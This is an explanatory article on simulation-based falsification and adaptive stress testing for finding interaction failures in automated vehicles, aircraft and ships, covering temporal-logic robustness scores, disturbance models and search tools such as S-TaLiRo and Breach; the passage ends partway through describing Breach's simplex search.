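# Simulation-based falsification and adaptive stress testing for finding interaction failures

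## Why search for failures instead of proving safety

Simulation-based falsification and adaptive stress testing (AST) are methods for finding circumstances in which an automated system breaks a safety requirement. Engineers have applied them to driving software, collision warning systems for airline pilots, and collision avoidance for ships. Both methods run the complete system in a simulation of its surroundings and change those surroundings from run to run, for example by making another car brake harder, a sensor reading drift, or the wind pick up. Falsification looks for any run that breaks the requirement, while AST looks for the most likely such run.

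The traditional alternative is to prove mathematically that no such run exists. A proof is better when one is possible, but it requires a mathematical description of the system and everything the system might encounter. For a car in traffic, that includes whatever other drivers might do, which nobody knows how to describe completely.

### The loop between a system and its surroundings

When a car's software detects a lorry ahead and brakes, the gap grows and the driver behind brakes too, so the next camera image shows a situation that the software helped create. Engineers call this cycle of sensing and acting a closed loop. It makes a recording of real traffic a poor test, because once the software brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the rest of the recording no longer matches the situation. A simulator avoids this problem by using the current state and the software's latest action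 to compute the state a fraction of a second later, and repeating this until the run ends.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, split such a simulator into two parts. The system under test is the controller whose failures the engineer wants to find; it receives observations and returns actions. The environment is everything the controller interacts with, including other road users, the weather and sensor noise. The search changes only certain quantities in the environment, called disturbances, such as wind strength or the acceleration of a neighbouring car.

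The search also usually treats the system under test as a black box, supplying inputs and reading outputs without using any knowledge of what happens in between. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose inner model is unknown or, as with large neural networks, too complex to reason about explicitly. The inner model is often unknown because of commercial secrecy. For example, a ship's subsystems may come from several suppliers, and a supplier can deliver a simulation model as compiled code, which hides the algorithm and protects the supplier's intellectual property (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*).

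### A braking example

Engineers who want a proof about a large system usually build a compositional proof. They give each component a contract that specifies what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. They verify each component against its own contract, then derive a property of the whole system from the contracts alone. The advantage is that the team responsible for the brakes, for example, doesn't have to analyse the cameras.

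A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The contract for its perception software guarantees a report of any obstacle in the lane within 0.5 seconds. The contract for its brakes guarantees a deceleration of 8 m/s² once the report arrives. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay. A vehicle that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which here is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The car can therefore stop within 35 m, and the engineers can prove that it will not run into anything if nothing enters the lane closer than 35 m ahead and nothing in the lane drives towards it.

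Now a second car, doing 12 m/s, moves into the lane 6 m ahead and holds its speed. Only the difference in speed matters here, and that is 8 m/s. To avoid a collision the first car needs a gap of at least

8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2 × 8) = 4 + 4 = 8 m.

The initial gap is 6 m. The perception software reports the obstacle after half a second, which is on time, but by then the gap has shrunk to 2 m. The brakes then deliver the 8 m/s² their contract requires, and the cars collide about 0.3 seconds later at a closing speed of 5.7 m/s. Both components met their contracts and the derivation contains no mistake, but the assumption about the environment was false. This is an interaction failure, which is a failure of the whole system caused by how its parts, or the agents around it, act on one another, though each part may meet its own specification. Sitorus and colleagues regard component-level verification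 as limited evidence about a ship because this kind of failure is possible.

The example also shows that breaking the assumption only loosely predicts a collision. If the second car cuts in 20 m ahead and holds its speed, it breaks the 35 m assumption and the theorem no longer applies, but the cars don't collide. If it cuts in 20 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 9 m. The first car still needs 35 m to stop, so any gap below 26 m ends in a crash. The minimum safe gap therefore ranges from 8 m to 26 m, depending on what the other driver does in the next 1.5 seconds.

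Regulators meet the same difficulty. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car within its lane. Its cut-in rule uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid a collision whenever that time, measured as the other car intrudes into the lane, exceeds

*v*<sub>rel</sub>/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

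where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the closing speed. This is the formula of the worked example divided through by the closing speed, with a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 s. At 8 m/s it gives 1.02 seconds, or about 8.1 m. The duty is built like a contract, too. It applies provided that the other car keeps its forward speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For other conditions the regulation concedes that the system may not fully achieve avoidance, though it still forbids the system to switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably. A cutting-in driver who then brakes falls among those other conditions.

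### Why a proof is often out of reach

The engineers could try to repair the proof by replacing the 35 m with a safe gap for every speed and braking pattern of the other car. They would then need similar conditions for motorcycles, for cargo that falls off a lorry, and for two cars that cut in from both sides on a wet road. Each new condition would still be an assumption, because no analysis of the car's software can establish whether real drivers respect it.

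The other obstacle is the complexity of the system itself. Corso and colleagues point out that formal verification considers every possible execution, so it often fails to scale to large problems. Two groups applied formal methods to ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s to succeed the warning system already carried by large airliners. One group used probabilistic model checking, in which a program works through all the states of a probabilistic model, and the other used an automated theorem prover. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues observe that such methods generally have to work on approximate representations, because the real system has too many internal variables. The first group, for instance, checked a simplified version of ACAS X. Results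 for a simplified version are still informative, but the simplification may have removed a fault that exists in the real system. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues instead ran the official compiled prototype.

For many practical systems, verification is also undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every instance of the problem, however much computing time it has. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) lists this among the reasons for turning to falsification.

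### What a single run can settle

A safety claim covers every sequence of disturbances that the environment allows. Let **x** be one complete sequence, *f*(**x**) the simulated run it produces, and ψ the set of runs that meet the requirement. The claim is that *f*(**x**) belongs to ψ for every allowed **x**. A single **x** for which this is false, called a counterexample, refutes the claim no matter how many earlier runs met the requirement. The 6 m cut-in is a counterexample, and anyone with the simulator can replay it and watch the collision.

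Runs without a failure are much weaker evidence. Ten thousand simulated cut-ins at gaps above 8 m, with the other car holding its speed, would all end safely even though the claim is false. A search also cannot try every possibility. Suppose the other driver chooses one of five accelerations every half second for ten seconds. That makes 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, different sequences for one car on one stretch of road. A computer that simulated a thousand of them per second would need about three thousand years.

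Corso and colleagues describe the usual practice as deeming a system safe once an adequate exploration has found no failure, or once the estimated probability of failure is low enough. Someone has to decide what counts as adequate. *Black Box Safety Validation*, Stanford AI Lab's plain-language companion to the Corso survey, treats how sure one can be of a system's safety after a search finds no failures as an open question. Statistical methods can answer parts of it, but they require assumptions about how the search chose its runs.

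This asymmetry has some limits. A counterexample refutes only a claim about the simulated car. If the simulator's brakes are weaker than the real ones, the real car might have stopped in time. A proof has the same weakness, since it concerns a mathematical model. A proof attempt can also be inconclusive, since, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues note, a property may still hold when an automated theorem prover fails to find a proof. And a finite run can refute only some kinds of requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. No finite run can refute "the car eventually reaches its exit", because the car might get there later. If the requirement sets a deadline of 100 seconds, a 100-second run can refute it.

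### Three tasks under one name

Engineers run searches in simulators for three purposes, and it is easy to misread a result obtained for one purpose as an answer to another. Corso and colleagues define the purposes as follows, where *p*(**x**) is the disturbance model, a probability distribution over sequences of disturbances.

| Task | What it asks for | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any violation | find **x** such that *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ |
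| Most-likely failure analysis | the violation with the highest likelihood | maximise *p*(**x**) subject to *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ |
| Failure probability estimation | how often violations occur | the probability that *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ when **x** follows *p* |

The cut-in example shows how they differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when cars cut in at 12 m/s and hold their speed, the gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 6 m. Falsification may return any gap below 8 m. Most falsification tools look for the run that breaks the requirement by the widest margin, so they would tend towards a gap of a metre or less. The most likely failure is a gap just under 8 m, where the probability density is about twenty times as high as at 1 m. The probability of failure is the probability of any gap below 8 m, which is 2.3% for such cut-ins.

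An engineer with a bug to fix may need only an example of a failure. Where some failure is always possible, engineers also need to know which failures are likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a collision that no controller could have avoided. A search that returns this collision has found a true violation, but engineers learn very little from it. In aviation, too, the likelihood of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) cannot fall to zero. According to Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, this is because surveillance data are noisy, pilots respond with a delay, and users would not accept a system that raised the alarm at every slight risk. The claim that such a system never permits a near mid-air collision is therefore false, and it is more useful to learn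 which near collisions are likely.

The third answer, an estimate of the probability of failure, is the one that Corso and colleagues tie to acceptance and certification. The second, the likeliest failure, cannot replace it because many individually unlikely failures can together pose more risk than the likeliest one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) raises a related problem with falsification, in which it includes AST: the search tends to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the others unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats estimation as a way to do all three jobs, because a method that maps the distribution of failures also finds individual failures and can then identify the likeliest.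 This is attractive when it is practical to run enough simulations. With plain random sampling, a failure that occurs once in a million runs takes a million runs, on average, to appear once, and estimating its frequency takes many more, though more efficient sampling methods reduce the number.

The answers also differ in how much they depend on the disturbance model. If the standard deviation of the gaps is really 8 m, the probability of failure rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, but the counterexample at 6 m is still a counterexample.

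### Origins

Falsification and adaptive stress testing (AST) began as separate lines of work. In 2010 Alexandre Donzé published Breach, a toolbox for the engineering software Matlab that could compute robustness, the margin by which a simulated run meets or violates a formal requirement. The next year a group at Arizona State University and the University of Colorado released S-TaLiRo, which searches for the run with the lowest robustness. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, noted that Breach did not yet support falsification for arbitrary models in Simulink, the Matlab companion in which much control software is designed. Verimag's *Breach* page now lists falsification by optimisation among the toolbox's functions, and Donzé (2020), in *BreachFlows*, reports industrial use, particularly by car makers. AST came out of aviation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented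 it at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference, with the ACAS X prototype as the system under test. Lee, Kochenderfer and two others applied it to autonomous cars in 2018, and Sitorus and colleagues now use a version of it on ships. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues still name Breach and S-TaLiRo as the mature toolchains for falsification, although their own program uses a language model to choose the next input. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches falsification and failure probability estimation alongside formal reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach.

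## Stating the requirement and choosing what may vary

Before the first simulation, an engineer has to write the safety requirement in a form a program can score, and decide which quantities in the environment the search may change and by how much. Mistakes in either step are easy to miss because the search will still return a result.

### The requirement as a formula

Falsification tools usually take requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing signals, which are quantities recorded over time, such as a car's speed. The simplest STL formula is an atom, which compares a signal with a limit at a single moment, as in speed ≤ 120. Atoms can be combined with *not*, *and* and *or*. The temporal operators *always*, *eventually* and *until* apply a formula over a window of time. For example, always<sub>[0,20]</sub> (speed ≤ 120) means that the speed is at most 120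 at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds. Operators can also nest, so always<sub>[0,70]</sub> eventually<sub>[0,30]</sub> (gap ≥ 15) means that, from any moment in the first 70 seconds, a gap of at least 15 occurs within the next 30 seconds.

A verdict of true or false is a poor guide for a search, because a near miss gets the same verdict as a run that was never in danger. STL therefore also has a numerical reading, called robustness, which is positive when a run meets the formula and negative when it breaks it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the standard rules, in which ρ(φ, *t*) is the robustness of the formula φ at time *t*:

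| Formula | Robustness at time *t* | In words |
|---|---|---|
| *h* ≥ 0 (atom) | *h*(*t*) | the distance to the limit |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, *t*) | the same distance with the opposite sign |
| φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> | min(ρ(φ<sub>1</sub>, *t*), ρ(φ<sub>2</sub>, *t*)) | the worse margin, since one failure breaks the whole |
| φ<sub>1</sub> or φ<sub>2</sub> | max(ρ(φ<sub>1</sub>, *t*), ρ(φ<sub>2</sub>, *t*)) | the better margin, since one success is enough |
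| always<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> φ | minimum of ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t*+*a* to *t*+*b* | the margin at the worst moment |
| eventually<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> φ | maximum of ρ(φ, *t*′) over the same window | the margin at the best moment |
| φ<sub>1</sub> until<sub>[*a*,*b*]</sub> φ<sub>2</sub> | maximum over *t*′ in the window of min(ρ(φ<sub>2</sub>, *t*′), lowest ρ(φ<sub>1</sub>) from *t* to *t*′) | for each moment at which φ<sub>2</sub> could take over, the worse of its margin then and φ<sub>1</sub>'s lowest margin so far; the best such moment counts |

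"If A then B" is shorthand for "(not A) or B", so its robustness is max(−ρ(A), ρ(B)).

The automatic transmission benchmark is a convenient example. It is a Simulink model of a car with two inputs, throttle (0 to 100) and brake (0 to 325), and three outputs, which are speed, engine speed and gear. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, include it among the models for a yearly competition between falsification tools. Its first requirement, AT1, is the speed limit above: at most 120 for 20 seconds. The atom has robustness 120 − speed, and *always* takes the minimum, so

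ρ(AT1) = min<sub>0≤*t*≤20</sub> (120 − speed(*t*)) = 120 − (peak speed in the first 20 seconds).

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe two runs. In the first, the throttle stays fully open for about 17 seconds and then closes gradually. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, which gives a robustness of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window ends, when the requirement no longer applies. In the second run, the throttle stays open throughout and the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness is about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample.

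A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether a requirement is met. Khandait and colleagues write AT1 with a strict limit, speed < 120. A car that peaks at exactly 120 violates this version but satisfies the one with speed ≤ 120, and its robustness is zero under both.

### Errors in the formula

According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), translating a requirement from ordinary language into a formal specification takes significant skill in formal methods, and engineers who use a language model to do it still need to check the output. Checking that output is also hard. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) concludes from tests with human participants that temporal logic specifications are not inherently readable, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how readable they are.

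Another requirement on the same car, AT6a, shows how easy it is to misread a formula:

(always<sub>[0,30]</sub> engine speed < 3000) → (always<sub>[0,4]</sub> speed < 35).

The requirement is that if the engine speed stays below 3000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A car doing 60 at 4 seconds would still meet it if the engine first reached 3000 rpm in the 29th second, because the "if" part would be false. A reader could easily mistake the requirement for a speed limit that applies while the engine is turning slowly.

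One way to reduce such errors is to let engineers write requirements in a notation they already use. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach at Volvo, where test engineers build requirements as Simulink block diagrams and a program converts them to STL. The program converted 94 requirements for two models of electric-vehicle parts. The formulas for one model, an electric machine, averaged 61 operators each, and the longest had 336, so they would be hard to write by hand.

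The conversion can preserve a requirement's meaning and still spoil its robustness score. A formula that only checks whether the diagram's final output is 1 or 0 has the right truth value but just two possible scores, so a near miss gets the same score as any other pass. Two formulas with identical meanings can also score differently. "If *c* then *a*, otherwise *b*" can become "(*c* and *a*) or (not *c* and *b*)" or "(if *c* then *a*) and (if not *c* then *b*)". With margins of 1 for *c*, 5 for *a* and 2 for *b*, the first version scores 1 and the second scores 2. The sign is the same, so neither version can produce a false counterexample, but the size of the score also guides the search.

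### When one signal hides another

Robustness is measured in the units of the signals, which causes trouble when a formula mixes units. Suppose that in a run of AT6a the engine speed peaks at 3500 rpm and the vehicle speed peaks at 30 in the first 4 seconds. The "if" part has robustness 3000 − 3500 = −500, and the "then" part has 35 − 30 = 5. The robustness of the whole formula is max(500, 5) = 500, which the vehicle speed does not affect. The table compares this run with four others.

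| Peak engine speed (30 s) | Peak speed (4 s) | Robustness of AT6a |
|---|---|---|
| 3500 | 30 | max(500, 5) = 500 |
| 3500 | 34 | max(500, 1) = 500 |
| 3400 | 20 | max(400, 15) = 400 |
| 2990 | 30 | max(−10, 5) = 5 |
| 2990 | 36 | max(−10, −1) = −1 |

The second run comes much closer to the speed limit than the first, but its score is the same. The third scores better than both, although its speed is further from the limit. A search that minimises robustness will therefore start by lowering the engine speed, most simply by driving gently, which also lowers the car's speed. With a speed margin of 5, the car's speed starts to affect the score only once the engine peaks below 3005 rpm. A counterexample like the last row needs a car that accelerates briskly at low engine speed, but for most of the search brisk acceleration does not improve the score.

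Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. They point out that the choice of units alone can make it worse. For example, the 500 above becomes 30,000 in revolutions per hour. AT6a is not unusual, since by their account most industrial requirements have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that countermeasure follows", which contains the same "or".

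One experiment isolated the effect of scale by multiplying a model's output and the limits on it in the requirement by the same constant, so that exactly the same inputs violated the requirement. One requirement limited both speed and engine speed. With speed at a hundredth of its normal scale, Breach found a violation in an average of 29.6 out of 30 trials. With speed at a thousand times its normal scale, the average was 0.2. The formula joins the two limits with "and", so the smaller margin sets the score, and inflating the speed margin leaves only engine speed to guide the search.

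### Remedies for the scale problem

The obvious remedy is normalisation, which divides each margin by the largest value it can take. If the engine's maximum speed is 4800 rpm, the 500 in AT6a becomes 500/1800 ≈ 0.28 and the 5 becomes 5/35 ≈ 0.14. The engine speed still sets the score here, but the vehicle speed would set it if the engine peaked below about 3257 rpm, instead of 3005 without normalisation. This is an improvement, although it requires knowing the range of every output, and for a black box those ranges may be guesses.

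The choice of range to divide by also matters. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example where a speed margin of 45, out of a possible 50, is divided by the range for engine speed and becomes 45/2100 ≈ 0.02, which makes a comfortable pass look like a near failure. The paper proposes dividing by the range of whichever part of the requirement sets the score. This corrects the size of the score, but the unscaled margins still determine which part sets it.

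Lidén Eddeland and colleagues changed the rules themselves. In their additive semantics, when both parts are true with margins *x* and *y*, an "or" scores *x* + *y* and an "and" scores 1/(1/*x* + 1/*y*). If AT6a uses the additive rule for its "or", the first run in the table scores 505 and the second 501, so the speed now has some effect on the score. Their rule for "if … then" also multiplies the margin of the "if" part by a constant that the tester chooses. With a constant of 0.01, the scores become 10 and 6.

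They apply the same idea to *always*, so the whole window counts, not only the worst moment. A run that comes close to failure twice then scores lower than one that does so once, which seems right. The drawback is that a run can come closer to failure than another run and still score higher, if it was safer for most of the remaining time.

In their experiments, neither set of rules was consistently better. On a requirement with five conditions on the gear, the additive rules led to a counterexample in 15 of 20 attempts and the standard rules in 4. On another requirement about gear changes, the additive rules succeeded in 4 attempts and the standard rules in 12, while a baseline that scored every pass as 100 and every failure as −100 succeeded in 13. They also built a small system that fails only when both of its inputs are high, but whose robustness rises as the inputs rise. The baseline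 found a failure in all 20 attempts at every setting, while the two robustness measures found one in only 3 attempts each at the hardest setting. Robustness is a heuristic, so it is worth running the baseline as well, as Lidén Eddeland and colleagues recommend.

A more radical remedy is to avoid comparing margins in different units. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, ForeSee, another of the competition tools, computes a numerical margin for a chosen part of the formula and a true-or-false verdict for the rest, and uses part of its search to find out which choice works best. For AT6a, it could score vehicle speed numerically and treat the condition on engine speed as a yes-or-no test. This removes the masking, but a run whose engine reaches 3500 rpm still meets the requirement at any vehicle speed, so the speed margin is useful only among runs that stay below 3000 rpm. Zhang, Hasuo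 and Arcaini's method also works on one part at a time, and chooses the part by comparing the search's progress on each relative to that part's earlier scores. On the rescaled requirement above, it averaged more than 27 successes in 30 trials at every scale.

Engineers can also supply a hint by writing a score for the particular model. ATheNA, a tool that Khandait and colleagues describe, combines this handwritten score with robustness. For AT6a, the score favours runs with an average throttle of about 45%, presumably because that is enough to reach 35 quickly without revving the engine. The ATheNA team derived such scores by reverse-engineering the models, which isn't possible with a true black box.

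### Turning inputs into a list of numbers

A throttle signal has a value at every instant, and no program can search over infinitely many independent values. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) set out the conditions for using their tool, S-TaLiRo. A finite number of parameters must determine each input signal, the initial states and inputs must lie in bounded sets, and the system must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same run. A simulator that draws fresh random sensor noise in every run isn't deterministic, so the noise has to become one of the inputs or stay fixed.

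The usual way to get a finite number of parameters is to choose the input's value at a few control points and interpolate between them. For AT1, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle, one every 8.3 seconds over a 50-second run, and three for the brake, at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. A cubic curve that doesn't overshoot connects the points. Each candidate input is then a list of ten numbers, and falsifying AT1 means searching a ten-dimensional box for a point at which 120 minus the peak speed is negative. The near miss described earlier is the point (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the counterexample has 100 for all seven throttle values and 0 for all three brake values. The last two throttle points, at 41.7 and 50 seconds, cannot affect the score because AT1 covers only the first 20 seconds.

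The choice of control points also excludes some behaviour. With one throttle point every 8.3 seconds, the search cannot represent a driver who stabs at the pedal for two seconds, so it cannot find a failure that needs this. Adding points would include that behaviour but enlarge the search space. Anyone who already suspected that full throttle breaks AT1 could use a single constant throttle value and find the failure almost at once. The competition rules therefore restrict how teams set up the inputs. In one format, teams choose their own control points and interpolation but must be able to justify the choice from the problem, without using knowledge of the solution. The other format fixes the shape of the signals and, for the transmission model, allows the inputs to jump at most once every five seconds.

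Some combinations of inputs may be impossible or irrelevant even though each value is within its range. The transmission benchmark allows full throttle and full brake together, which few drivers would apply. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) argues that a counterexample is useless if it breaks a constraint on the inputs, and proposes writing the constraint itself in STL. When an input breaks the constraint, its score depends mainly on how large the violation is, so the search moves back towards admissible inputs before it looks for failures.

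### Initial states and other agents

A search can vary only the initial conditions, with no inputs that change over time. In the competition's F-16 benchmark, the system under test is a controller that should keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and the search varies only the initial roll, pitch and yaw. Pitch, for example, may range from −72° to −63°. This is a three-dimensional search for a starting orientation from which the controller cannot recover within 15 seconds.

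Where other vehicles or people are present, the engineer has to decide which of them may misbehave. The chasing-cars benchmark has five cars. The search controls the throttle and brake of the first, and a fixed algorithm drives the other four. One of the requirements limits the distance between the fourth and fifth cars, so the search can violate it only through a disturbance that passes from car to car. This makes the benchmark useful for finding interaction failures, but it leaves out the case in which the third driver brakes for no reason. Letting the search control all five cars would include that case, but in the competition's fixed format, which has 20 segments for each pedal, the search would have to choose 200 numbers instead of 40.

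Each of these choices is an assumption about the environment, like those in a component's contract. In the cut-in example, a search that lets the other car choose its gap but makes it hold its speed relies on a false assumption, as the contract-based proof did. A theorem has to state its assumptions, but those of a search may be scattered across a configuration file as ranges, control points and default behaviours, so anyone who reports a search result should list them.

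### Where disturbance models come from

Ranges are enough for plain falsification. A search for likely failures, or an estimate of their probability, also needs a disturbance model.

Engineers can fit the model to recorded data if they have enough, but failures tend to lie in the tails of the distribution, where there are few records. With the invented distribution of cut-in gaps used earlier, a sample of 200 recorded cut-ins would contain about five gaps below 8 m and, in three samples out of four, none below 2 m. The shape of the fitted curve in that range is therefore mostly an assumption. Where there are no records, engineers rely on expert judgement, such as estimates of how hard and how often other drivers brake. Likelihoods based on such judgement are best read as a ranking of failures by plausibility, not as frequencies.

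A third option is to start from the sensor's specification. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck by adding errors to its estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. Real sensor errors have skewed distributions that are expensive to measure and differ between hardware configurations. They therefore used a normal distribution with mean zero whose spread grows with distance, to represent the largest errors that the requirement on the sensors would permit:

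σ<sub>*x*</sub> = 0.02*x* + 1 along the road, and σ<sub>*y*</sub> = 0.00625*y* + 0.2 across it.

For a car 50 m ahead, the standard error in position along the road is 2 m. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the requirement will produce errors no larger than those in the simulation, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

The argument is attractive because it ties the result to a specification that somebody can enforce. But it covers only the size of the errors, not their pattern over time. The model treats errors at successive time steps as independent, so ten successive readings that all place the car more than 2 m too far ahead have a probability of about one in a hundred million under the model. A sensor with a constant offset slightly above 2 m would produce such a sequence every time, with a typical error barely larger than the model's.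 For the bound to cover this case, a sensor requirement would also have to limit persistent errors.

### Signs that the ranges are wrong

If the ranges are too narrow, the search finds no failures, and the result looks the same as for a safe system. In the cut-in example, this happens if the gap can vary from 10 to 40 m but the other car is not allowed to brake.

If the run with the lowest robustness lies at the edge of a range, a slightly wider range might have contained a failure. The AT1 counterexample is at a corner of its box, with the throttle at its maximum and the brake at zero. Those are mechanical limits, so the ranges can't be widened. But the counterexample exceeds the speed limit by only 0.2, and an engineer who had capped the throttle at 95 as a reasonable maximum would probably have found no violation. When an edge is set by judgement, such as a maximum wind speed, it is worth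 widening the range and running the search again.

Ranges that are too wide produce many failures from which engineers learn little. If the other car in the cut-in example may brake at 12 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the largest gap that can end in a collision grows from 26 m to 29 m, but collisions at those extra distances require the car to brake harder than ordinary road tyres allow. One check is whether any controller could have avoided the failure. Warner and colleagues applied this check to nine collisions found with a generative model that proposes sequences of sensor errors. They classed four as unavoidable because avoiding them would at some point have required the truck to brake at more than 7 m/s², which was beyond its capability. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some of the four.

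Engineers can search for the smallest departure from normal conditions that causes a failure, instead of deciding in advance how widely the parameters may vary. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* because large deviations make violations easy to find, but small ones are more likely to occur in practice. In one of their examples, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart with a fixed force. With a 1 kg cart, the pole stays up at a force of 10 N but falls at 20 N. The search then looks for the smallest change in mass and force that makes the pole fall. Measuring that change requires comparing kilograms with newtons, and a change of one unit doubles the mass but alters the force by only a tenth. The parameters therefore need normalising, just as the margins did.

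## Searching for any violation: S-TaLiRo, Breach and their successors

Once an engineer has turned the requirement into a robustness score and the environment into a list of numbers, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. A program generates a list of inputs, the simulator runs it, a monitor computes the robustness of the run, and the program uses that score to generate the next list. The loop ends when a score is negative or the search reaches its limit on simulation runs. If S-TaLiRo runs out of time, it returns the least robust run it found. Annapureddy and colleagues suggest that this run may help a developer see why the requirement holds or where to aim the next search.

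Falsification tools differ mainly in their search engine, the part that chooses the next input. A black-box simulator doesn't supply the score's gradient, so the engine can't follow it towards lower scores. Instead, the engine predicts from earlier runs which new inputs will score low, and it stalls when the assumption behind that prediction is wrong. The usual baseline is uniform random sampling, which ignores the scores and draws each input value independently from its range.

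### S-TaLiRo's random walk

S-TaLiRo's original engine keeps one current input *x* with robustness *f*(*x*). As Abbas and colleagues describe it, each iteration has four steps:

1. Propose a new input *x*′ near *x*.
2. Simulate it and compute *f*(*x*′).
3. Compute α = exp(−β(*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*))), where β is a positive constant.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is at most α, move to *x*′. Otherwise stay at *x*.

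A proposal with a lower score has α above 1, so the walk always accepts it. The walk sometimes accepts a worse proposal too, which lets it leave a local minimum that contains no violation. Suppose the current margin on AT1 (the requirement that speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds) is 10 and the proposal's margin is 12. With β = 0.5, the walk accepts with probability e<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37, and with β = 5, the probability falls to e<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.00005. The walk wanders if β is too small and gets stuck if β is too large, so S-TaLiRo adjusts β during the search, aiming to accept about as many proposals as it rejects.

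To propose an input, the program picks a random direction from *x*, finds where a line in that direction leaves the allowed region, and chooses a point on the segment inside. This "hit-and-run" scheme never proposes a forbidden input.

In the long run, the walk visits each input with a frequency proportional to e<sup>−β*f*(*x*)</sup>, so it will eventually find a violation if one exists. But the time this takes grows with the number of possible inputs, and ten parameters with a hundred values each give 10<sup>20</sup> inputs. The walk is useful in practice only if inputs close to a low-scoring input tend to score low too.

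Abbas and colleagues compared the walk with random sampling, giving each up to 1,000 simulations and repeating every experiment 100 times. On one hard requirement for the automatic transmission, the walk found a violation in 51 repetitions and random sampling in none. On an easier one, random sampling succeeded in all 100 and the walk in 97. They also tested a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. With input values between −0.45 and 0.45, the walk succeeded 84 times and random sampling 81. When they narrowed the range to ±0.35, which made violations rarer, the walk succeeded 21 times and random sampling once. Following the score therefore helps mostly on hard problems.

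The walk gets no guidance where the score is flat or points the wrong way. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, tested a model whose output depends on its operating mode. The model enters the mode that breaks the requirement only when each of eight inputs lies in a particular tenth of its range, which has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> if the inputs are random. S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing, a walk of the kind just described, found no violation in 3,000 simulations. Their own method, tabu search, restricts the inputs to a grid, keeps a list of points it has already visited, and restarts at random when progress stops. It needed 2,058 simulations to find a violation on an evenly spaced grid, and 233 on a grid that allowed the eight inputs only the values 0, 10, 90 and 100. The second grid arguably reveals part of the answer, but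 Deshmukh and colleagues say a design engineer can easily supply such values.

### Breach's simplex search

Breach used a different optimizer, the Nelder–Mead method, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. This method keeps a simplex, a set with one more point than there are parameters, and repeatedly replaces the worst point.

Suppose the driver holds both pedals still, so an input is a pair (throttle, brake). The simplex then has three points, say (60, 50), (80, 50) and (60, 20), with margins of 70, 50 and 60. The worst is (60, 50), which has the largest margin. The method reflects it through the midpoint of the other two, (70, 35), and simulates the result, (80, 20). If that scores better than all three, the method tries a point twice as far from the midpoint, (90, 5). If it scores badly, the method tries a point closer to the midpoint, and if that also scores badly, it shrinks the whole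 simplex towards its best point.

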